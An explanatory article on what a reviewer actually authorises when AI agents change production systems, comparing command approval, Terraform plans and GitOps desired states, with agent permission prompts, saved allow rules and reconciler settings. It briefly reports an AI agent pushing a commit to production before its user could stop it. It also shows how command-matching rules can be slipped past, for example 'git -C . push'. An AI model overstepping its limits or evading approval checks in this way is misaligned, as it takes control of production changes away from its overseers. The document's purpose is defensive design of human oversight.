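# Approving desired states or approving commands when AI agents change production systems

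## What can a person approve before a production system changes?

A production system is the set of running computers, programs and data that an organisation's customers or staff depend on, as distinct from the copies engineers use for development and testing. Mistakes in it affect users immediately, so many organisations want someone other than the author to approve a change before it takes effect. The unit of approval is what that person approves. It may be the instructions that the machines will carry out, in order, or a description of how the system should be after the change, from which software later works out the instructions.

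The author of a change may now be an AI agent. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. An agent with operational tools, which create, alter and delete parts of a production system, can take down a shop's checkout page, while one that can only search the web cannot. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, built prototype agents for four routes into a cloud provider's systems: programming libraries, a command line, description files, and clicks in a web portal. All four routes end in calls to the provider's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. So whatever the reviewer approves, commands eventually run. The units of approval differ in whether a person saw those commands beforehand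 and in who or what chose them.

### Commands, states and reconcilers

A command is an instruction to do something now, such as a line typed into a shell or a call to a cloud provider's API. Many examples below come from Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines (a cluster). Its command-line tool, kubectl, can act directly on whatever is running, and the Kubernetes project recommends using it this way for beginners and for one-off tasks.

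A desired state is a written description of how part of a system should be, without the steps that get it there. The actual state is how the running system is at a given moment. Kubernetes' *Controllers* uses a thermostat as an example. The setting on the dial is the desired state, the temperature of the room is the actual state, and the device switches the heating on or off to bring the room closer to the setting. In a computer system, a reconciler, also called a controller, does this job by repeatedly comparing the actual state with the desired state and acting to remove the difference. A cluster has many reconcilers, each responsible for its own type of object. A reconciler may read the actual state from a copy, which may be out of date, instead of checking the live system each time. In the model of Kubernetes set out in *Cache-Consistent Dynamic Load Balancing for Kubernetes Controllers*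 (2026), a controller reads the state of its objects from a local copy, which reduces the load on the central server and the data store.

Even when nobody proposes a change, reconcilers have drift to correct. Drift is a difference between actual and desired state that arises after someone has applied the desired state. *RIVA* (2026) lists manual hotfixes, automated scaling and emergency interventions among its causes, but also uses the term for resources that came out wrong when a tool first created them. Drift is common where people use a web console or a command line alongside description files, the situation that *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) addresses. The agent in that paper, NSync, reads the record of API calls and edits the files until they match the system, rather than changing the system to match the files. Whether a team should correct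 the system or the description depends on which is wrong, and the team can't tell that from the difference alone.

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same result as performing it once. "Set the number of copies to six" is idempotent, but "add three copies" is not, because each run adds three more. Idempotence matters wherever software retries or repeats operations, which is most of what a reconciler does.

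Descriptions are text, so a team can keep them in a version-controlled repository, which keeps every earlier version. People propose changes to the repository through pull requests, which others can inspect, discuss and approve before someone merges them into the main version. In GitOps, a reconciler pulls the merged description from the repository and applies it continuously. The standards project OpenGitOps publishes four principles for this practice.

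### One change in three forms

Suppose that a shop runs three copies of a web service and one database. A sale starts on Friday. The shop's engineers ask an AI agent to prepare for it, and the agent proposes to raise the number of copies from three to six. It could put this proposal to a reviewer as a command:

```
kubectl scale --replicas=6 deployment/web
```

It could instead open a pull request that alters one line in a file, where the old line read `replicas: 3`:

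```
replicas: 6
```

Or it could show a plan, which is a list of actions computed from a desired state and a snapshot of the actual state, shown before anything runs:

```
web service: update in place
    replicas: 3 -> 6
1 resource to change
```

The best-known plans come from Terraform, a HashiCorp program that creates and changes cloud resources from description files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the existing resources, compares them with the files, and proposes the actions that would make the resources match the files.

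For this change, the three forms look nearly interchangeable, and a reviewer who understands one will understand the others. Even the command partly describes a desired state. Kubernetes' *kubectl scale* defines `--replicas` as the new desired number of copies. The command stores that number in the cluster, and controllers then start the additional copies. The approval is still for a command, because the reviewer agreed to one instruction that runs once.

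For other changes, commands and desired states show a reviewer different things. Yang and colleagues asked their agents to change a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud from the type "standard" to the type "spot". Azure cannot make this change on a live machine, so an agent working by command has to save the machine's disk image, delete the machine and create another from the image. In a Terraform file, the same change is an edit to a single attribute, and Terraform handles the deletion and re-creation itself. The word "delete" would have appeared in the commands, but a reviewer of the file would have seen only one word replaced by another, much as in the shop's pull request, and would have needed outside knowledge of Azure to tell that this edit, unlike the shop's, destroys a machine.

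### Notation

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let S be the set of all states that the system could be in, and let s be the state it is in now. A command is a function c from states to states: given s, it produces c(s). A sequence of commands c₁, c₂, …, cₙ produces

cₙ(… c₂(c₁(s)) …)

so the result depends on the commands, on their order and on the s from which they started. Commands can also fail. Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha (2015), in *Rehearsal*, allow for this in their formal model of Puppet, a language for describing how machines should be set up. In that model an operation takes a filesystem and returns either a new filesystem or an error. A command is idempotent if c(c(s)) = c(s) for every s.

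A desired state is a set G, which contains every state that satisfies the description. G can contain many states because a description always leaves things out. The shop's line `replicas: 6` is true of a system with six copies whether its database is busy or idle. *OpenGitOps 1.0 is finally here and why you should care* (Garfield and Rigby, 2021) notes that a desired state generally leaves out persistent application data, such as the contents of a database. The shop's files may fix the version and size of its database, but they will not list the orders in it. G can therefore include both a state in which the order table is full and one in which it is empty, and a reconciler that compares the system with the files would find nothing to correct in either.

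G can also be empty. Shambaugh and colleagues give a Puppet description that asks for the programming language Perl to be absent and the compiler for the language Go to be present. On Ubuntu 14.04, the Linux version they used, the Go package needed Perl, so no state satisfies both lines, and a reviewer who approved them would have approved an impossible result. Puppet could not detect this, and passed two commands to the system's package manager. If the package manager removed Perl first, installing Go brought Perl back, and the machine ended with both. If it installed Go first, removing Perl also removed Go, and the machine ended with neither. In the notation, c₂(c₁(s)) and c₁(c₂(s)) differ. Always removing Perl first did not help, because a machine that had both packages lost both, and the next run installed both again.

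A reconciler R is a rule that picks an action a from the actual state s and the set of desired states G. At each step, it chooses a = R(s, G), the system moves to a(s), and the reconciler compares the new state with G. When s is in G, the reconciler does nothing until something moves the system out of G. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this process may never bring a cluster to a stable state.

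A plan consists of a snapshot s₀ and a list of actions a₁, …, aₖ. Its forecast is the state that those actions produce from s₀. If the system has moved to some other state s₁ by the time the actions run, the forecast no longer applies. HashiCorp warns that changes made in the meantime can alter the final effect, and says teams should check the final plan again before they apply it.

From these definitions follows a contrast, which the evidence has to bear out or correct:

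- Approving commands fixes the actions and leaves the result dependent on s.
- Approving a desired state fixes the result, for whatever the description covers, and leaves the actions open.
- Approving a plan fixes the actions and forecasts the result, for one snapshot.

The shop example shows how much the result can depend on s. Suppose the reviewer approves the change on Wednesday and it runs on Thursday. In between, a colleague may have changed the number of copies by hand. The table gives the resulting number of copies. It includes a script that adds three copies to the current number, and the scale command with kubectl's option `--current-replicas=3`, which makes the command fail unless exactly three copies are configured. For the commands, assume that no reconciler is keeping the service matched to an older file.

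| Situation on Thursday | `--replicas=6` | `--replicas=6` with `--current-replicas=3` | Script that adds three | `replicas: 6`, reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still 3 copies | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A colleague has set 5 | 6 | error, stays at 5 | 8 | 6 |
| A colleague has set 8 | 6 | error, stays at 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Still 3 copies; a colleague sets 4 after the change | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The plain scale command and the file give the same result in every row except the last. The command acts once, but the approved file stays in force, so the reconciler undoes the colleague's later change whether or not there was a good reason for it. In the row with eight copies, both methods cut the shop to six on the eve of the sale, although the reviewer approved six to add capacity. Wednesday's plan read "3 -> 6", so it didn't show the reduction. A fresh plan on Thursday would have read "8 -> 6", which a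 reviewer could hardly miss. A command with a precondition also catches the problem, because it ties the approval to the one starting state the reviewer had in mind.

### The tool and the thing approved

Engineers usually sort tools into imperative ones, which take commands, and declarative ones, which take descriptions of a desired state. Using declarative tools does not guarantee that an organisation's people are approving desired states, or that the results will be repeatable and harmless.

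The scale command is imperative but also idempotent, because a second run leaves the shop at six copies. Declarative descriptions can fail to be idempotent. Another Puppet example in *Rehearsal* copies a file to a new place and then requires the original to be absent. The first run succeeds, but every later run fails because the file to copy is gone, even though each line can be repeated safely on its own.

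Declarative tools also accept destructive commands. `kubectl delete -f` deletes the objects described in a file, so a reviewer could approve the file without knowing that the objects were about to be deleted. Terraform has a destroy mode, whose plan aims to remove every object that Terraform manages in that configuration, and a `-replace` option, which destroys and re-creates a resource that would otherwise have needed a small update or none. Terraform files can also contain commands. HashiCorp's *Invoke an action* covers "actions", preset operations that start something outside Terraform, such as a small program on Amazon's cloud, and leave Terraform's managed resources unchanged. A team can attach an action to an event, such as an update to a particular resource. A pull request that adds an action looks like any other edit to a description, but the person who merges it has approved a command.

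So you can't tell much from the name of the tool about what a reviewer has authorised. Suppose Terraform manages the shop's web service. If the agent asks "May I run `terraform apply`?" and the reviewer says yes, the reviewer has approved a command, whose effect depends on files and a system state they may not have looked at. If the reviewer reads and merges the pull request that changes three to six, they have approved a desired state. By default, Terraform also lists its proposed actions and waits for an answer, and a reviewer who says yes at that prompt has approved a plan. Of the three reviewers, only this one has seen "3 -> 6" computed from the running system.

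## What does approving a command authorize?

Suppose the shop's agent proposes running the scale command instead of opening a pull request. The language model behind the agent only writes the text `kubectl scale --replicas=6 deployment/web`. A second program that an engineer has installed on a laptop or server checks whether a person has to see the command and, if so, shows it to them. If the person approves, the program passes the text to a shell, which runs it with the session's credentials, often the engineer's own. The output goes back to the model, which writes the next command.

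Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, follows this pattern. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt for a shell command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and up to four answers: yes; yes, without asking again for `npm test *`; yes, and switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the person; and no. The person can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. If they answer yes, the model gets the comment only after the command has run and returned its result. A reviewer who answers "yes, but check first that nobody else is scaling the service" has therefore authorised the command without the check. To get the check done first, they would have to answer no and give the check as the reason.

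OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control for its agent, Codex. A sandbox limits which files the agent's commands can write and whether they can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, commands that need the network require approval, so Codex would ask before scaling the shop's service. Codex also asks before every call to an outside tool that carries a "destructive" label, but this safeguard depends on the tool's developer having applied the label. Google Cloud's *kubectl-ai*, an open-source agent for Kubernetes that Google does not officially support, asks for confirmation before running commands that modify resources, and one setting turns this off.

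In any of these tools, a plain yes covers one run of one text.

### What "always allow" covers

Prompts interrupt people, so agent tools offer to save an answer, but how widely the saved answer applies varies a good deal. Claude Code saves a text pattern for shell commands and applies it in every later session in the same repository. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex saves the allowed command in the user's personal settings, which are not specific to one project. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes an agent in which "Always allow" applies to the whole tool on that machine. Running SQL counts as a tool there, so choosing "Always allow" for a harmless database query can also allow later statements that change data.

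The person has then approved a set of commands after seeing only one of them. The Claude Code rule `Bash(kubectl scale *)` would let the shop's agent set the web service to six copies. It would also let the agent set it to zero copies or scale any other service, because the asterisk stands for any text.

Both coding agents guard against the simplest abuse of such rules, chaining a dangerous command to a permitted one. If a user has allowed `git add`, Codex still won't automatically run `git add . && rm -rf /`, because it splits the line and checks the deletion separately. Claude Code also splits lines. Codex splits only simple chains. If a script contains variables, redirected output or loops, Codex treats it as a single command, so a rule allowing one part doesn't allow the rest.

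Matching a command's text remains a weak way to control its effects. Anthropic warns that a rule to block `git push` does not catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A rule can also allow too much. Devbox is a program that starts other programs, so a rule that allows `devbox run *` allows any command after `run`, including the deletion command `rm -rf`.

### What the text leaves out

A command's effect depends largely on circumstances that its text doesn't specify. An example prompt in Seqera's *Command approval* shows the line `rm -rf ./build/` with options to approve, reject or edit it. The command deletes the `build` folder in the current directory, but the example doesn't show which directory that is. In *Do not ask permission, if it was already granted*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that it had asked four times about "exactly the same command", each time in a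 different folder. If that command had been `rm -rf ./build/`, each approval would have authorized deleting a different folder.

The command often doesn't show the account or the cluster either. The shop's scale command doesn't name a cluster. kubectl reads it from a configuration file on the machine, which may still point to the test cluster if an engineer looked at it an hour ago, or may point to production. Variables also hide the target. A Google tutorial has the reader set `PROJECT_ID` from the current configuration, then run commands that create an account and grant it permissions on `${PROJECT_ID}`. The text of the second command is the same for every project, so someone approving it can't tell from the text which project the new account will have permissions on.

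`npm test` runs whatever the project's files define as its tests, so an agent that may edit those files can change what the approved command does. *app-server*, a change to Codex's source code by Chen, includes a sample approval request whose command is the path of a script called `notes_info` and lists its type as "unknown". A reviewer has to open the script to learn what it does. Even plain Git commands can start other programs, because a repository may contain hooks, small scripts that Git runs at certain moments. Claude Code therefore asks for approval again when a command moves to a different directory and runs Git there, even if each part would have been harmless alone.

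Part of the missing context can go into the command. The shop's agent could have proposed this:

```
kubectl --context=shop-production --namespace=store \
  scale --current-replicas=3 --replicas=6 deployment/web
```

Here the reviewer can see the intended cluster, the section of it that holds the service, and the number of copies the agent believes are running. But `shop-production` is only a label that the local configuration file pairs with a cluster and a set of credentials. ClawKit, a third-party site, offers add-on instructions for agents. Its instructions for Google's cloud direct the agent instead to display the active account and project before any operation and to confirm the target with the user, which helps if the agent complies.

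### Between the yes and the run

No wording can include the whole state of the system. If a reviewer approves command c while the system is in state s₀, and the command runs when it is in s₁, the result is c(s₁), not the c(s₀) the reviewer had in mind. At a terminal, the gap between approval and execution is usually seconds, and little changes. But the relevant s₀ may be older than the prompt, because the agent chose its command from what it had read earlier. The prompt may also have waited on the screen while the reviewer was away.

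A saved rule sets no limit on the time between approval and execution. Someone who allows `kubectl scale *` in March also authorises a run in October, when the system may have different services and a different load.

Software can guard against changes between approval and execution by rechecking individual facts just before it acts. When one of Claude Code's file tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location that passed the permission check, since someone could have redirected the path in between. Similarly, the option `--current-replicas=3` checks that there are still three copies before the command changes the number. Each check covers only the fact that its author thought to include.

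### Retries and half-finished work

Suppose the reviewer approved the script that adds three copies to the current number. The shop has three copies when the agent runs the script. The cluster raises the number to six, but the reply gets lost and the script reports a timeout. The agent can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived, so it runs the script again. The table shows how many copies the shop ends up with.

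| What lay behind the timeout | No retry | "Add three", retried | "Set to six", retried | "Set to six if there are three", retried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The request worked, the reply got lost | 6 | 9 | 6 | error, stays at 6 |

In the bottom row, the reviewer approved c and the shop got c(c(s)), which is nine copies for "add three". "Set to six" is idempotent, so the agent can repeat it safely as long as nobody else changes the number meanwhile. The version with a precondition also leaves six copies, but the second attempt returns an error that could mislead an agent into "repairing" a change that had worked. Reading the current number before the second attempt avoids these problems. Whether a person sees the second attempt depends on where the retry happens. If the agent proposes the command again, a new prompt appears, unless a saved rule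 covers it. If the script has its own retry loop, the first approval covered every attempt.

A sequence of commands adds another difficulty because it can stop partway through. Suppose the shop wants to upgrade one of its servers, which sits behind a load balancer, a device that distributes customers' requests among several servers. The agent proposes four steps.

| After | Version installed | Service | Customers' requests |
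|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | running | arriving |
| Step 1: take the server out of the load balancer | 1 | running | none |
| Step 2: stop the service | 1 | stopped | none |
| Step 3: install version 2 | 2 | stopped | none |
| Step 4: start the service and put the server back | 2 | running | arriving |

The reviewer approved c₄(c₃(c₂(c₁(s)))), but if the connection drops after step three, the result is c₃(c₂(c₁(s))). The server has the new version but sits idle, so the shop goes into the sale with one server fewer. Nobody approved stopping there. Finishing the change takes only step four, while undoing it requires reinstalling version 1, starting it and returning the server to the load balancer, and nobody has written or approved those commands.

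Running the whole sequence again may not work either, since step one now tries to remove a server that is already out. Whether the later steps still run depends on how the commands are joined. In a shell, `a && b` runs b only if a succeeded, whereas `a; b` runs b regardless. With semicolons, a failed installation in step three would not prevent step four from returning the server to customer traffic. A careful reviewer can see the separators in the command's text, but can't see the cluster or the directory there.

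An agent can stop partway through a change even if its connection holds. kubectl-ai stops after 20 iterations by default. A reviewer who approves steps one at a time and rejects the fourth also leaves the server idle, and in Claude Code, rejecting a step without a comment ends the agent's turn. Rejecting a step leaves the system in its current state, which may be worse than its state before the first approval.

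### One step, a whole script or a named operation

The shop could ask its reviewer for four approvals for the upgrade, one for each step. The reviewer can then look at the output of each step before agreeing to the next, and can change the plan if the installation prints a warning. This takes attention, because upgrading ten servers would mean forty prompts, most of them identical except for a server's name.

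Approving the four steps as one script takes a single decision and lets the reviewer judge their order and how failures are handled together. But the reviewer has to foresee every intermediate state, and if the prompt shows only the script's file name, they also have to make sure the file they read is the one that runs.

The shop could also write the upgrade once as a named operation, test it, and let the agent supply only the server and version, as in `upgrade-server(server=web-2, version=2)`. The program can check that web-2 exists and that enough other servers are running, and it can include a tested rollback for a failure after step three. The reviewer now approves two values and relies on the program for the rest.

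In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues argue for giving automation a named operation instead of full access. They compare ways of sending a new configuration file to a group of web servers. If the automation logs in to each server with full access to the operating system, it can deliver the file, but it can also permanently stop the web server, start another program in its place, or read any data it can reach. The login can be replaced by a short script that accepts a configuration file, checks it and restarts the server. The automation's key then lets it run only that script. They rate the full login "poor" for auditing and for limiting permissions, and the short script "good" for both. They say that someone who approves a request to such a narrow interface can be much more confident about what they are authorising. These ratings are the judgement of experienced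 engineers and were not tested by experiment, but the reasoning is easy to check, because a request that can do only one thing is harder to misread.

Narrow interfaces have limits. Barrett and colleagues note that an attacker could still push a harmful configuration file through the short script, so the operation is only as safe as its input checks. Writing such scripts for many different tasks is also hard. Emergencies require actions that nobody foresaw, so Google keeps a "breakglass" route that bypasses the normal controls. Its drawback is that an auditor who sees a log entry for an unrestricted session learns almost nothing about what the person did in it.

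### Google's safe proxies

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the book that contains that chapter, also describes multi-party authorization, Google's practice of requiring a second person to approve an engineer's actions in production. Google's concern is an ordinary mistake, in which an engineer runs a command-line tool with the wrong scope selector (the part that specifies which machines the command applies to) and could stop several customer-facing services at once.

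An engineer or a program sends the command to a safe proxy, a server between them and the production system, instead of connecting to that system directly. Google gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop a job on Borg, its internal system for running programs across many machines. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group and, because the command is sensitive, waits for someone from a group of lead administrators to approve it. The proxy then runs the command and sends the output back to the engineer. It logs the requests and the checks, and the target systems refuse direct connections outside emergencies. The proxy acts on behalf of the person who asked and does not use powers of its own, so an attacker who hijacks it does not automatically gain access to everything.

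The sample policy for this proxy lets an administrator run the Borg tool with any parameters once a lead has approved. The lead is therefore still approving a free-form command. The policy specifies who may request a command and who must approve it, but the lead has to notice a wrong selector. Google also uses proxies to limit the rate of changes such as restarts, so that a mistake reaches the machines gradually.

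Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod, the programme that includes the proxies, could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of the outages the company evaluated. The programme requires every change to production to be made by automation, validated beforehand by software, or triggered through an audited emergency mechanism. Because the estimate covers the whole programme, we can't use it to determine how much the second person's approval contributes.

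Barrett and colleagues add that an engineer may not dare to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from a colleague standing at their desk. If people can't say no, the system is of little value, and software can't fix that. The same pressure can arise when an agent makes the request, because the person waiting for its work may be senior to the approver.

### Approval steps in runbooks

A runbook is a written sequence of operational steps, and services such as AWS Systems Manager, which manages machines on Amazon's cloud, can execute one automatically. Its `aws:approve` step pauses the run until enough people have approved. The runbook's author can put this step anywhere, name up to ten possible approvers, and set how many of them must approve (one by default).

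What the approver can still prevent depends on where the run pauses. A pause at the start of the shop's upgrade lets the approver prevent every step. A pause between steps three and four lets someone test the new version before customers reach it, but the server sits idle until the approver answers. By default the run waits up to seven days, and the author can extend that to thirty. An approver who answers on the sixth day starts steps written for the system as it was six days earlier, so they need to check the system's current state as well as the request.

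An approver may learn of the request from a notification with free-form text. In AWS's sample runbook, whoever starts the run supplies that text, so an agent that started a run would write it. The approver can and should open the details of the automation before deciding. Approval also doesn't give the run any permissions. AWS's *Run an automation that requires approvals* describes a run that acts with the permissions of the user who started it, so the agent's own account needs to be restricted even if the approver is careful.

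Amazon also supplies finished runbooks with a built-in approval step. AWS's *Systems Manager Automation Runbook Reference* lists one called `AWS-StopEC2InstanceWithApproval`. (An EC2 instance is a rented virtual machine.) This comes close to the named operation because the steps are fixed and the request supplies the parameters.

### Where command approval works well

Someone who reviews a command knows which action they are approving, such as the deletion in the Azure example. They also control the order in which commands run. In the Puppet example with Perl and Go, the result depended on an order that no person had chosen. Someone approving two separate commands would at least have chosen the order, and could have checked what the first command did before approving the second.

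Approving commands works best for diagnosis. When the shop's checkout page fails, what to check second depends on what the first check finds, so nobody can write the investigation down in advance as a desired state. Read-only commands also avoid most of the problems described above. They leave the state unchanged (c(s) = s), so the system stays as it was even if a command is retried or the investigation stops halfway. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex, which can run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs` without asking so that it can inspect a cluster while debugging. Claude Code also runs a built-in list of read-only commands without asking for approval.

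A command that only reads data can still do harm by disclosing it. Claude Code lets the agent run `ps aux`, which lists the programs running on a machine, without approval. In manual mode, it asks a person before running `ps auxe`, because the `e` also prints the programs' environment variables, where many teams keep passwords.

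## What does approving a desired state authorize?

The shop's agent can also prepare for the sale without sending the cluster any commands. It changes one line of a file from three copies to six and opens a pull request. Automatic checks run, for instance to confirm that the file is valid and that six doesn't exceed the shop's limit. An engineer reads the changed line, approves it and merges it, but at this point the shop still has three copies.

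A reconciler, such as the open-source Argo CD or Flux for Kubernetes, then carries out the change. In the first example in Flux's *Kustomization*, Flux fetches the repository every five minutes. When it finds a new version, it builds the object descriptions from the files, validates them against the cluster's API and applies them. Kubernetes' own controllers then start the three extra copies. If the shop has configured health checks, Flux watches the rollout and reports the application as ready, or as not ready if the rollout fails or takes too long. "Ready" means only that the new copies started successfully, so the checkout page could still be rejecting every credit card.

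The agent took part only in the first step and needed just permission to propose changes to a repository, whereas an agent that runs kubectl needs credentials for the cluster. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* describes a similar advantage for build and release pipelines, which write to the repository and no longer need access to Argo CD's server. The reconciler holds the permissions to change production. Flux can run under an account with restricted permissions, which also limits what an approved description can change.

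### The origin of GitOps and its four principles

Weaveworks, a Kubernetes tools company, introduced GitOps in 2017, and its founder, Alexis Richardson, coined the term. He told SiliconANGLE (2022) that the company had recovered very quickly from an outage, and that people who heard about it replied that they couldn't even get Kubernetes started. SE Radio's *Alexis Richardson on GitOps* (2020) mentions Weaveworks recovering from a wipeout of its entire infrastructure, presumably the same event.

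Weaveworks defined GitOps in short as "operations by pull request". According to RedMonk's *Oh Hai GitOps. What is GitOps?* (2017), the company kept a description of its whole system in one repository and changed the system through pull requests. Programs compared that description with the running system and sent a chat message when they differed, and other tools could then make them match again. Atlassian's Kubernetes team had arrived at a similar practice under a different name. Dmitrichenko (2017), a Weaveworks engineer, said in *GitOps* that "we didn't have to do anything very new or clever".

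The four principles that OpenGitOps publishes are stricter than this early practice, because they require software to correct differences continuously:

1. **Declarative.** People express the desired state as a description.
2. **Versioned and immutable.** The store keeps a complete history and does not let anyone alter an old version.
3. **Pulled automatically.** Software fetches the description from its source.
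4. **Continuously reconciled.** Software keeps observing the actual state and attempts to apply the desired one.

A file can break the second principle even if it is in a repository. Garfield and Rigby give the example of a description that specifies the "latest" version of a program. The text stays the same while the program changes, so there is no earlier version to return to. Someone who approves that line also approves future releases of the program.

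None of the four principles mentions a pull request or a human reviewer. A reconciler applies whatever reaches the branch it follows, so approval depends entirely on the repository's rules about who may write to that branch. *How I took down prod*, by blendedlabs, describes a June 2026 incident in which an AI agent pushed a commit straight to such a repository before its user could stop it, and Flux applied the commit.

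### The reconciliation loop

Stripped of details, a reconciler runs this program:

```
repeat:
    G = the newest merged description
    s = the actual state
    for each difference between s and G:
        act to remove it    # create, change or, if pruning is on, delete
    report the result
    wait for the next interval or the next merge
```

In each round, the reconciler acts on the current difference between the desired and actual states, and it needs no record of how that difference arose. Suppose the shop's reconciler crashes. While it is down, the team merges the change to six copies, a colleague deletes the web service by mistake, and the team merges a further change to eight. When the reconciler restarts, it reads "eight", finds no web service and creates one with eight copies. A program that reacted to individual events would have missed all three, and would have to receive them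 later, in order and exactly once, to reach the correct state.

For the same reason, Garfield and Rigby say that a GitOps system may use notifications to speed things up but shouldn't rely on them exclusively. A new merge and a manual change in the cluster both create a difference between the desired and actual states, and the reconciler treats them alike.

The shop never had six copies that afternoon, although a reviewer had approved six. Skipping a number of copies is harmless, but some changes depend on an intermediate state. For example, a database may have to hold both the old and the new form of a table until every program has switched over. If the team merges both steps before the reconciler next reads the description, the reconciler reads only the second. *Prodspec and Annealing* (Palatin and Beyer, 2021), which describes the reconciler that Google built for its own services, advises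 waiting until production has reached the intermediate state before changing the description again.

### An approval that stays in force

Unlike an approved command, a merged description remains in force until another merge replaces it or someone pauses the reconciler. In Flux's example, the reconciler checks for drift every ten minutes and corrects it. If an engineer reduces the shop's web service from six copies to four to relieve an overloaded database, Flux restores the six within ten minutes without a new review, because Wednesday's approval still applies. To keep four copies, the engineer has to merge a description that specifies four or suspend reconciliation, which also stops new versions from reaching the cluster.

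With Argo CD's defaults, an unrelated change can later undo a manual one. Even when automatic sync is on ("sync" is its word for applying the description), a manual change in the cluster does not trigger a sync unless the team has also enabled self-healing. So there are still four copies the next morning, when somebody merges a new banner image for the same application. The merge triggers a sync, which also restores six copies. The reviewer of the banner had no reason to think about the database.

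Continuous enforcement avoids a worse version of this problem. In Google's podcast interview *Automation with Pierre Palatin*, Palatin, a co-creator of Google's reconciler, says that without continuous enforcement, differences between configuration and production pile up. An engineer then pushes a small change and, with it, two weeks of other people's changes that the engineer knows nothing about. He attributes a number of Google's outages to this. When a change takes effect soon after the merge, it also runs under roughly the conditions its author had in mind, while the author is still at work and remembers it.

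### One merge, many clusters

Argo CD's ApplicationSets feature creates many applications from one template. According to AWS's *Argo CD ApplicationSets*, it can deploy automatically to every cluster registered with Argo CD. Suppose the shop expands to twenty countries, each with its own cluster. One changed line in the template now starts sixty extra copies, and a typo in it reaches all twenty countries. If the team registers a twenty-first cluster next month, that cluster also gets the approved description, although it didn't exist when the reviewer read the line.

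By default, all the clusters that use a shared template change together. Argo CD's *ApplicationSet Progressive Rollout Strategy* (2022) proposed updating them in stages so that a configuration mistake would affect fewer systems. Staged updates now exist, but Argo CD's *Progressive Syncs* still describes them as experimental, and an administrator has to switch them on. A reviewer of a shared template therefore needs to know how many clusters use it and whether they change in stages, but the file may not include this information.

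### When an omission is an instruction

Suppose the agent tidies up the shop's repository by removing a file that describes an old image-resizing service. If pruning is on, the reconciler deletes the service; if it is off, the service keeps running but the reconciler no longer manages it. Turning pruning on therefore shrinks G, the set of acceptable states, from states with or without the service to only those without it. Two identical pull requests can authorize different things, depending on a setting that may be in another file.

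Flux requires every team to set pruning to true or false. If someone deletes the Flux object that manages a group of files, Flux also prunes everything that object had applied by default. Argo CD leaves pruning off unless the team enables it, and even then will not prune all of an application's resources unless another option allows it.

That last safeguard catches an empty description but not an incomplete one. If the shop's files describe forty objects and a faulty script writes out only twenty, pruning deletes the other twenty. Palatin and Beyer consider partial output the most common failure of configuration systems. Many of Google's internal users asked for deletion by omission, but they report that Google generally refuses it because of the risk to production. To delete an object, an engineer must keep it in the description and mark it for removal. Palatin and Beyer admit that managing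 the marks is troublesome, but say the rule has prevented numerous accidental removals. It also helps reviewers, who see a request to delete instead of a missing entry.

Teams that want to keep pruning can protect individual objects. With Argo CD's *Sync Options*, they can exempt an object from pruning or require a person to confirm before Argo CD prunes it. The documentation recommends requiring confirmation for critical objects such as namespaces (sections of a cluster that contain many other objects). Confirmation adds a second human approval, for a deletion that Argo CD has already identified.

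### Settings that decide how much a merge releases

What a merge authorizes depends on both the text of the pull request and the reconciler's configuration. The table lists the main options.

| Question | Argo CD | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Does a merge take effect by itself? | Only with automatic sync on | Yes, unless someone has suspended reconciliation |
| How soon does the reconciler look? | Within three minutes by default | At the interval the team sets for the repository, five minutes in the example |
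| Does it reverse manual changes? | Only with self-healing on, by default after five seconds | Yes, at each interval, ten minutes in the example |
| Does it delete what the files no longer describe? | Not by default | The team must choose yes or no |
| Can a team protect one object from pruning? | Yes, or require confirmation | Yes, with a label or annotation |

Under manual sync, merging a change and applying it are separate decisions. The reviewer approves a description of the desired state, and later a person commands Argo CD to apply it. This command normally applies every change merged since the previous sync. If five pull requests have accumulated, each with its own reviewer, the person who starts the sync may be the only one able to notice that the changes don't work together.

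Argo CD's *Sync Windows* describes periods when Argo CD may or may not apply changes. A team defines a window by its start time, its length and the applications it affects. The shop could forbid changes during Friday's sale but still let an engineer start a sync by hand. Puzzle's *Sync Windows*, a training exercise, notes that Argo CD has no windows by default, so a change can take effect at any hour until a team adds one. While a window blocks changes, a merged description waits in the repository. If automatic sync is on when the window ends, Argo CD can apply a change that somebody approved two days earlier for different circumstances.

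Standing approval doesn't always lead to unlimited attempts, either. If a sync fails, Argo CD does not automatically try the same version again unless the team has configured retries. The repository may then specify six while the shop runs three, and only someone who reads the reported status will know.

### Google's move from workflows to desired states

Palatin and Beyer give the fullest published account of an organisation making this change. By 2013 Google had begun to outgrow its workflows, which were written sequences of steps like the shop's four-step server upgrade. A typical workflow tried a new program version in one cluster, installed it a few machines at a time in others, then ran a test. Workflows took so much effort to write that engineers wrote them only for frequent changes. They often made rarer changes by hand, and any scripts for them were frequently out of date.

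Workflows also depended on assumptions about the rest of production, such as that the test cluster was receiving real traffic and that no outage was in progress. Engineers added checks for these conditions, but with hundreds of services, each workflow had to account for what the others were doing. The number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of workflows, since ten workflows form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

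Google started developing two systems around 2015. Prodspec holds the desired state, which Google calls intent, and Annealing makes production match it.

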